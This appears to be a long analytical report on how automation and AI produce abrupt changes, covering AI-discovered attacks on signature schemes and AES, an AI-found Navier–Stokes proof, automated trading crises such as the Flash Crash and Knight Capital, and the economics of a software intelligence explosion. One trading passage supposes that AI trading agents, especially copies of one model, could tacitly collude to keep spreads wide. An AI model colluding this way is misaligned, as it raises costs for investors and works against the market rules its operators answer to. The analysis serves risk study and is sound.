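On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) posted another attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. For HAWK-512, the previous provable method needed searches in 513 dimensions, while theirs needs 385 and Claude's needs 257. Qtonic Quantum also mentions a weaker attack that a researcher had found with GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July.

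Claude may therefore have brought the discovery forward by weeks or months rather than years. Schemes could also be broken suddenly without AI. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. The main change in 2026 was that a researcher without specialist knowledge could look for such an attack in a week, then use the same system on another scheme.

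This matters most for schemes that few experts have studied. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that public-key methods, including signatures, are more exposed than the ciphers that encrypt bulk data. Public-key methods depend on a few neatly structured mathematical problems, whereas designers deliberately make ciphers messy. Too few people have examined those problems to rule out better attacks.

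Mythos Preview's attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it works only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

### If the scheme had been in wide use

The same discovery about a widely used scheme would have exposed all its users at once, which is the condition for many outcomes to change together. Those users could not have responded in 17 hours. Withdrawing a candidate takes one message to a mailing list, but replacing a deployed scheme requires a new standard, new software and sometimes new hardware. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method before either can drop the old one.

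The current move to quantum-resistant methods gives an idea of how long such a change takes. NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published the main standards, ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, in August 2024. After choosing another scheme, HQC, NIST allowed about two more years to turn it into a final standard (*HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*). In October 2026, ten years after the call for proposals, Moody, Perlner and colleagues were still setting out how US agencies should make the change (*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2026). In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for completing most of the move.

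Organisations would switch faster in an emergency, especially if they already had a second scheme installed. But even if half of the remaining systems switched every year, an eighth would still be exposed after three years. Encryption, unlike signatures, has a further problem because an attacker can record messages now and read them once an attack exists. Changing the scheme later does not protect those messages.

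Whoever finds a weakness might also keep it secret. Anthropic published its attack, but a spy agency might prefer to keep reading other people's messages. The HAWK case suggests that such a secret might not last long, since several groups were approaching the same weakness within weeks of each other. But defenders cannot start replacing a scheme until they know it is weak, and replacing it takes much longer than rediscovering the weakness would. So an attacker may gain a great deal even if the secret does not last long.

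The closest thing to a real test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of lattice problem behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a group of 21 independent cryptographers found no practical threat. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The algorithm gains its advantage as one dimension of the problem grows, but the standards fix that dimension at 256.

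The announcement still caused alarm. On 2 December, US cyber agencies said that recent AI discoveries affected some cryptography in use, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography*, 2026). The experts Geller consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

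The 21 cryptographers want organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. They also expect others to improve the attack, and consider it a key question whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. If they do, organisations that had just finished changing their cryptography would have to change it again.

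### A proof with no opponent

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, shows that a singularity can form, even if the only outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

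This result also rested on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singularities by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow. By 2023 they could do this for the Euler equations, a related set that leaves out friction. However, the force they needed was not smooth, and the prize problem required a smooth one. Progress had been gradual for a decade, but the prize question stayed open until somebody removed this last obstacle.

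An outcome can therefore change abruptly without an adversary, provided that it is discrete, somebody can reach it and others can check it. The equations could not adapt to the agents' methods, and nobody can now undo the result. But it had little effect outside mathematics. Real fluids consist of molecules, so Quanta Magazine expects no immediate practical consequences. An opponent matters because someone then loses when the question is settled. If a widely used signature scheme failed, criminals would gain at its users' expense.

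Codebreaking combines the two situations. Like an equation, a published scheme does not react while an attacker searches it for a weakness, and the attacker can fail any number of times without alerting anyone. The contest begins once the weakness is known, and the defenders are slow to respond.

The mathematicians had rivals, though not opponents. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced solutions to closely related problems, which they had found using AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI denies seeing any of it before it was released, but says it cannot rule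 out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It acknowledged that they had solved one of the Euler problems first.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The race for credit is close to winner-take-all. A rumour was enough to make OpenAI spend millions of dollars on the problem. The race also led Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish earlier than planned, and Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, calling it "AI slop".

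### What 10,000 agents added

OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample. About 100 agents solved an unforced version of the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used its programming agent Codex to collect their most useful ideas, and passed these on to other groups. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

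This arrangement suits a problem with no opponent, because a failed attempt uses only computing time. As with an agent's retries, extra groups help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Giving the groups different approaches makes a shared failure less likely, and sharing ideas lets a group build on another's partial success. Using many agents also saved time. In 88 hours, 10,000 agents can do at most as much as one agent working for 100 years, and only if they divide the work without repeating each other.

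The evidence does not show how much of the success came from this integration. OpenAI used a new model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the effort. It has not reported how a single agent, or 100 agents, would have done on Navier–Stokes with the same model. The HAWK attack needed far fewer resources, and the clearest benefit of using several agents there was that one revived an idea another had dropped.

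Checking was the other essential part. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real, so 10,000 agents without a reliable check could bury a correct proof under false ones. Lean provided that check for Navier–Stokes, although people still had to confirm that the Lean statement was the one they wanted to prove. For HAWK, anyone could check the attack by running the program to see whether it recovered a key. The AES attack requires far too much computation to be checked that way. Mythos Preview devised it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

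## Automated trading

A firm that loses one trade in a financial market can win the next a second later, whereas a signature scheme stays broken once somebody breaks it. Most major markets are now almost entirely electronic, and programs compete in them thousands of times a day. Traders therefore have years of experience with automated systems that interact faster than people can follow.

This speed has two effects that people often confuse. One is the speed race, in which programs compete to be the first to trade on public news. The fastest takes all the profit, but the overall effect is a small, steady cost to trading. The other is a cascade, in which falling prices cause more selling, which makes prices fall further. A cascade has no single winner, but it can move a whole market within minutes.

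### The speed race

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose firm A offers 1,000 shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $100.01 each. Then the price of futures on the same index (contracts whose value rises and falls with it) jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.05. A's offer is stale, because it still reflects the old price. The rest takes a fraction of a second:

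1. A's program sees the jump and asks the exchange to cancel the offer.
2. Four other firms' programs see the same jump and send orders to buy at $100.01.
3. The exchange handles the five messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If A's message arrives first, A loses nothing. If another firm's arrives first, that firm buys all 1,000 shares and gains about $40 at A's expense. The other messages fail, even if they were only a few millionths of a second behind.

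If all five firms are equally fast, A avoids the loss only one time in five. A covers the expected loss by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for it. Nobody in the example has inside information. Economists call the practice latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race for trading speed on the rule that exchanges process messages one by one. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises their study of S&P 500 futures and the main fund tracking the index between 2005 and 2011. Over a minute or longer, the two prices moved almost perfectly together, but over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) the correlation disappeared. Each sharp move therefore opened a brief gap between them. The median gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011,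 but the profit from exploiting it stayed the same.

Competition shortened the time in which a firm could collect this profit, but it didn't reduce the profit as it normally would. The profit depends on how far the price has jumped and how many shares are still on offer at the old price, and faster reactions don't change either. The effect on a single firm can still be abrupt. A firm that needed 20 milliseconds to react would have been in time for more than half of the gaps in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011, even if no rival beat it to them.

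Trading firms spend heavily to avoid being slower than their rivals. In 2010 a private company built a $300 million cable that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and some firms reportedly paid $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave links had made it look obsolete. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm has to buy speed to protect itself, but when all of them do, none is better off and investors bear the cost.

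### What the races cost

For a long time, researchers could not see most of these races because public trading records leave out failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used complete records from the London Stock Exchange, about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and others failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first.

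An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day between traders' messages to the exchange, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the exchange processed the later message first because its computers varied slightly in speed. These races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22 percent of the share's trading volume.

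Three firms won about 55 percent of the races and six firms won 82 percent. The same firms also lost most often, and the top three lost about two-thirds of all races. Among the fastest firms, then, the result of a race depends heavily on luck, while a slower firm has almost no chance. Traders outside the top six provided 58 percent of the offers taken in races but took only 20 percent of them, so money flowed from slower firms to faster ones.

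The average race was worth about £2, and only one in ten was worth more than about £7. The 350 shares in the study had about 71,000 races a day, worth about £140,000 in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth £60 million a year in Britain and around $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide (with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The cost is about half a basis point of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent, which matters to large investors but hardly at all to households.

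Winner-take-all races add up to a steady tax on trading because they are numerous and each is small. The most successful firm in the study won 21 percent of races. If the races were independent and there were 71,000 a day, it would win about 14,900, and on 95 percent of days its total would be within 1.5 percent of that. The number of races ranged from 48,000 to 144,000 a day, but total trading also varied, so the cost per pound traded stayed roughly constant. Winning £2 in one race also barely helps a firm win the next, whereas the German breakthrough at Sedan made the rest of the campaign easier.

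Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders and match them all at once at fixed intervals, for example every 100 milliseconds. A lead of 5 microseconds would then matter only if the news came in the last 5 microseconds of an interval, about one time in 20,000. The rest of the time, firms that wanted the stale offer would have to outbid each other.

Better language models would not change this contest much. Even a fast model needs longer than 46 microseconds to produce a single word, so the typical race would be over before it answered. Models can help engineers write faster trading programs, but this would mostly change which firms win.

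The London figures are from 2015, and researchers cannot easily repeat the measurement elsewhere. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), whose public data do not include failed attempts. Trades there often happen within a few microseconds of each other, but that could reflect races, quick reactions to the previous trade, or how the exchange processes orders.

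### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) concluded that the main trigger was a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

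The times in the table come from the regulators' report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues and in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Worries about European government debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 percent. Standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. |
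| 2:32 | The fund's program began selling. Fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 of them. The E-mini price fell about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders traded 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 percent, and standing orders to buy shrank to $58 million. |
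| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price stabilised and then began to recover. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finished selling, by then in a rising market. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its level before the crash. |

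The arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares. When E-minis became cheaper than the shares in the index, they bought E-minis and sold the shares. This is normally useful because it keeps the two prices close together.

The fund's own sales could also lead its program to sell more. When fast traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold more in response. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands *n* times in the following minute. The program would then sell another 0.09*n* contracts for each one sold, so its sales would grow if *n* was above about 11. In reality the program also responded to everyone else's trading, and it stopped at 75,000 contracts. But the example shows why volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb, which was one of the regulators' main lessons.

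Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level records of every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell constantly but hold little for long. These traders made up about a third of trading volume on an ordinary day, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers, who also stand ready to buy and sell, together never held more than 1,500. The fund was trying to sell more than 12 times as much as both groups combined were willing to hold.

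The high-frequency traders also did not change their behaviour. The relationship between their holdings and the price was statistically the same during the crash as on the previous three days. The crash can therefore be explained without any program malfunctioning or abruptly changing its strategy. The trading that worked on ordinary days failed when selling exceeded what the traders could absorb.

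The fund's order reached that threshold because of its speed. Within the previous year, the same fund manager had spread a trade at least as large over about five hours, using a mixture of human and automated trading. In May the program took about 20 minutes, so it sold roughly 15 times as fast. Traders were already nervous that day, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. Still, handing an ordinary task to a program that was no better at predicting prices may have been enough to change the outcome.

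CME disputed the regulators' emphasis on the fund. In the reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said the order was only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the fund was selling. But volume counts a contract again each time traders resell it, so it is better to compare the order with the amount intermediaries were willing to hold. By that measure, the order was very large. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen which found that half of the fund's sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price. The fund was thus more sensitive to price than the regulators' description suggests, although it still sold very quickly.

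The crisis in individual shares had a different cause. Many firms had programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far. People then had to decide whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and how much more risk their firm could take. Some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many stopped buying or offered much lower prices. In some shares, the only remaining offers were placeholders that market makers had posted because they were required to quote a price, so some trades took place at a penny and others at $100,000.

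Each firm had good reason to pause, but so many paused at once that too few buyers were left. The damage was limited because more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their earlier prices. Exchanges later cancelled only the trades that were more than 60 percent off, so investors who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

### Knight Capital

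Two years later, the trading system of Knight Capital, an American broker, failed without any crash in the wider market. The firm used an automated order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It changed the router's code in the summer of 2012. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician did not copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked.

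A Knight Capital server still had an old function that used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter years earlier without testing whether the function still worked. On 1 August 2012, orders for a new New York Stock Exchange programme triggered the function, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The router could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

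While processing 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, according to the SEC. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares, including about $3.5 billion in 80 companies, according to a Courthouse News report on the SEC's order. Knight lost more than $460 million getting rid of its positions.

Better integration could have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Advisor.ca reports that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and that staff did not act on them that day. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards, in the first case under its market access rule.

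No opponent was trying to break Knight's system, although other traders profited from its mistakes. An automated firm can therefore cross a threshold by accident as well as through an opponent's advantage. The effect was far more abrupt for Knight than for the market, because the error affected only one firm's router. If many brokers had run the same code with the same missing update, they might all have failed on the same morning.

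### What circuit breakers stopped

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. On the day of the Flash Crash, the CME's safeguard checked whether a chain of stop orders (orders to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level) would move the E-mini price more than six index points, or about half a percent. The safeguard paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does every morning.

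The E-mini price stopped falling almost immediately after the pause. A single case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the mechanism is plausible. Few buyers could respond while the price was changing every few milliseconds, and the auction let them all compete for the same contracts at once. Five seconds was enough in a market of programs with access to new orders. The pause did not help individual shares, whose worst trades came mostly after E-mini trading resumed. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger because the main index did not fall far enough.

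Exchanges therefore introduced circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010. These stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Problems with this rule included too many halts in large companies' shares, halts caused by erroneous trades, and poor auctions when trading resumed (Moise 2023). From 2013 exchanges replaced it with limit up-limit down (SEC, *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, 2019). This system blocks trades outside a band around the recent price but lets trading continue inside it, so a mistaken order at a penny no longer goes through and need not stop everyone else's trading.

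Under the simpler market-wide breakers in force in 2020, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closed the market for the day, according to IFLR's *Primer*. Market-wide breakers had triggered only once before, in 1997, but they triggered on four days in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. On 9 March, prices rose slightly after the pause, then fell again and closed lower. Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* describes the same pattern on 12 and 16 March.

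The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, nevertheless judged those pauses effective. Its study found that on average returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed, according to DerivSource. Exchanges have an interest in that conclusion because they run the circuit breakers, but it is consistent with the falls later in the day. A pause can interrupt selling that causes more selling, but investors in 2020 had real bad news to react to, which a pause could not change.

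Circuit breakers respond to price moves, so they do not protect a firm from its own errors. Knight Capital needed a limit on its own orders, such as a rule that stopped its order router once it had traded more shares than customers had ordered.

### Trading agents and the size of their advantage

Language models are too slow to compete on speed, but trading firms could use them for decisions that take seconds or hours, such as interpreting news, choosing what to buy and deciding when to stop. A very small advantage in these decisions can make the difference between profit and loss. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right "50.75 percent of the time" and that this was enough to make billions.

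Because luck averages out over many rounds, a trader making 100,000 independent bets of equal size at even odds will almost certainly lose money if it is right 49.5 percent of the time and make money if it is right 50.5 percent of the time. But its profit grows gradually, from an average of 1 cent per dollar bet at 50.5 percent to 2 cents at 51 percent. Its trades also reduce the opportunity, because buying an underpriced share raises the price. Better predictions are therefore less likely to have an abrupt effect on the market than on a single firm.

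Showing that an agent has such an edge takes many trades. A trader with a success rate of 50.75 percent needs about 12,000 independent bets before its results stand out clearly from luck, so a contest with a few hundred trades per agent provides little evidence about which is best. Researchers can test an agent on past prices instead, but its language model's training data may include what happened next, in which case the agent could appear to predict events that the model had already learned about.

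Agents might also make money by not competing, even if their firms never communicate or make an agreement. Suppose six market makers each keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices and share the profit equally. One of them could narrow its gap slightly and take all the profit for one round, but the others would then narrow theirs and the profit would disappear. Keeping the wide gap is worth at least as much if a firm values profit one round from now at five-sixths or more of the same profit today. This condition is easy to meet when a round lasts seconds, because such a short delay barely reduces the value of the profit.

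Copies of the same model might collude more easily than unrelated programs, since each is likely to respond to a price cut in a similar way. New firms could still enter and undercut them. If collusion did occur, investors would pay slightly more on every trade, as they do because of the speed race.

### When many traders use one model

The greater danger is that agents sell or withdraw together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this risk mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own. Financial regulation usually assumes that when one firm makes a mistake, others can absorb the loss. If many firms use agents built on the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once, and adding more firms does not spread the risk.

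Suppose 100 firms use trading agents, and each agent misreads the news on 1 percent of days and wrongly sells 500 contracts. Assume the market can absorb 6,000 contracts, about the most that intermediaries held in the E-mini in May 2010. If the mistakes are independent, an average of one firm sells by mistake each day, and the chance of more than 12 doing so on the same day is less than one in a billion. If all 100 agents always make the same mistakes, the average is still one a day, but on two or three days a year the firms sell a total of 50,000 contracts.

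The danger appears once about a dozen of the 100 firms share a model, because their combined sales then reach 6,000 contracts. The effect could therefore be abrupt even if adoption were gradual. The true threshold would probably be higher, since arbitrageurs and long-term investors also buy. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders other than the intermediaries absorbed most of the imbalance in the 2010 flash crash. But the threshold can also fall quickly, as standing orders to buy E-minis did that day.

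The weakest assumption is that agents with the same model would make the same mistakes. Most sets of METR's repeated runs were all successes or all failures, which gives some reason to expect this. But trading firms give their agents different data, instructions and risk limits. They also have an incentive to differ, because a trade is less profitable when everyone else is making it. This incentive is weaker for decisions about when to stop trading, because copying a cautious competitor is safer than being the last buyer.

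Agents can also act alike without sharing a model. In 2010, firms with different systems withdrew for similar reasons because they were all watching the same prices. Nagaraj and Lee model this possibility by letting agents respond to each other. If agents follow others more closely under stress, they begin to move together even without a common fault. Using several models would then reduce the risk of a shared error but would not prevent a rush to sell.

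Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and circuit breakers cannot remove the risk of an irreversible loss, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. The result follows from their assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action in time. Much of the Flash Crash was reversible, because prices recovered and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Their argument therefore applies more to losses that bankrupt a firm before anyone can step in than to a brief fall in prices. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and describe fitting their model to real market data as an open problem.

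Firms may have little reason to reduce this dependence on their own. If one model is slightly better than the rest, each firm gains by choosing it, but the whole market bears the risk created when they all do. The shared model also becomes a more valuable target for attackers, who could use one weakness against many firms. In the example, a regulator who watched only prices would see nothing unusual as the number of firms using the same model rose from two to ten.

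## Automating AI research

AI research may contain a slower version of the feedback loop in a market cascade, where selling causes more selling. AI systems already help write the programs that train and run AI systems. Better programs let a company run more copies of a model on the same computers, and those copies can look for the next improvement. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, progress could speed up sharply without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

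AI already speeds up its own development on a small scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. A saving that small barely affects how soon anyone finds the next one, but this feedback loop would matter much more if AI did most of the research.

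### When each improvement speeds up the next

Having more researchers speeds up improvements, but they find the easy ones first, so later improvements take more work. The returns to research, r, defined as the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, determine which effect is stronger.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Let E be all the research effort so far. In suitable units,

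A = E^r

To double A, the researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. Compared with the previous doubling, it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. The critical value is r = 1, at which every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

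| r | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 1.2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five years, which is impossible because software on a fixed set of computers must eventually approach some limit. The value of r falls as the software nears that limit.

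The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the critical value is still 1, but the doublings speed up or slow down more gradually.

At first, progress looks similar whether r is slightly above or slightly below the critical value. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the second takes 5.3 months at r = 1.2 and 7.1 months at r = 0.8. Efficiency is hard to measure precisely, so an observer might need several more doublings to tell which path a company was on.

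The calculation also assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology. It gives a company more AI labour from the same computers, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work needs people, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times faster. To speed it up further, models have to become capable of doing more of that tenth.

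Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine three unknowns: the initial speed-up when AI takes over all AI research, the returns to further research, and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They estimate that if someone builds AI that can do all the research, there is a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress at the current pace would then happen in one year.

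### Estimating the returns

In principle, r is simple to estimate. A researcher picks a field of software and counts how many times total research effort and efficiency have each doubled. If effort doubled five times, r is 1.2 if efficiency doubled six times and 0.8 if it doubled four times, so a modest error in either count can reverse the forecast.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which would mean an r above 1. Whitfill and Wu, more cautiously, say a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues found an r above 1 possible, but on imperfect evidence that differed between fields. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the claims rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence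 for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and proposes targeted experiments to settle the question.

The historical data also come from a period when people did the research and had more computing power each year. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would do the research on a fixed number of computers. An r of 1.2 estimated from the historical data might partly reflect the extra computers, in which case it would overstate what adding researchers alone could achieve.

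### Computing power for experiments

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI that usually means training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Better software can supply more researchers but not more chips. If research needs both, a company could end up with a million AI researchers and too few chips to run their experiments.

How serious this is depends on how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. For example, researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn from small tests what they would otherwise learn from large ones. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company will use about 26 percent more computing power per researcher if σ is 2.6, 10 percent more if σ is 1, and the same amount if σ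 is zero.

Whitfill and Wu combine computing power K and labour L into a single measure of research effort:

F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much computing power matters. The table shows what happens if γ is one half and AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while computing power stays the same. The last column restates the conditions for an explosion in terms of r.

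| σ | Research effort rises | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | Progress would have to accelerate even with constant research effort |
| 1 | 32 times | r above 2 |
| 2 | 266 times | r above 1 |

When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and extra labour soon stops helping. An explosion would then require software improvements to make further ones so much easier to find that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the earlier condition applies. At exactly 1, the threshold depends on the weights. If labour's weight is 0.55, r has to exceed about 1.8, so an r of 1.2 would not be enough.

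Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate of 2.58 makes computing power and labor strong substitutes.

In a second model, the input that matters is the number of experiments near the size of the best AI models, because useful experiments may have to grow as those models do. This changed the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

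The estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, each by much more than its statistical error, so collecting more of the same data would not reconcile them. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the best models. Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. If a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of those runs, and companies use the saved compute to train larger models, the number of useful experiments stays the same and the bottleneck remains.

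It is hard to tell from the data which of the two models is right. The researchers had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this model's estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first model has better data, but its result changed when they controlled for the computing power used in training, which should not have happened if the model were right.

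### Code and research at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on whether the loop is under way comes from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's own programs in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code. Infobae reported in October, citing a securities filing, that the share had passed 90 percent in September.

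The timing of the increase suggests that both integration and better models mattered. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting text for an engineer to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer.

By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae reported that the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times. Anthropic itself warned in June that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The later figure must overstate it too, since useful output per engineer is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in a single quarter.

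Writing code is also only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only so far. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and need a fixed amount of other work for every piece of code. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output and the amount of useful code they write. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that each piece of code doesn't need a fixed amount of other work or that much of the extra code is worth little.

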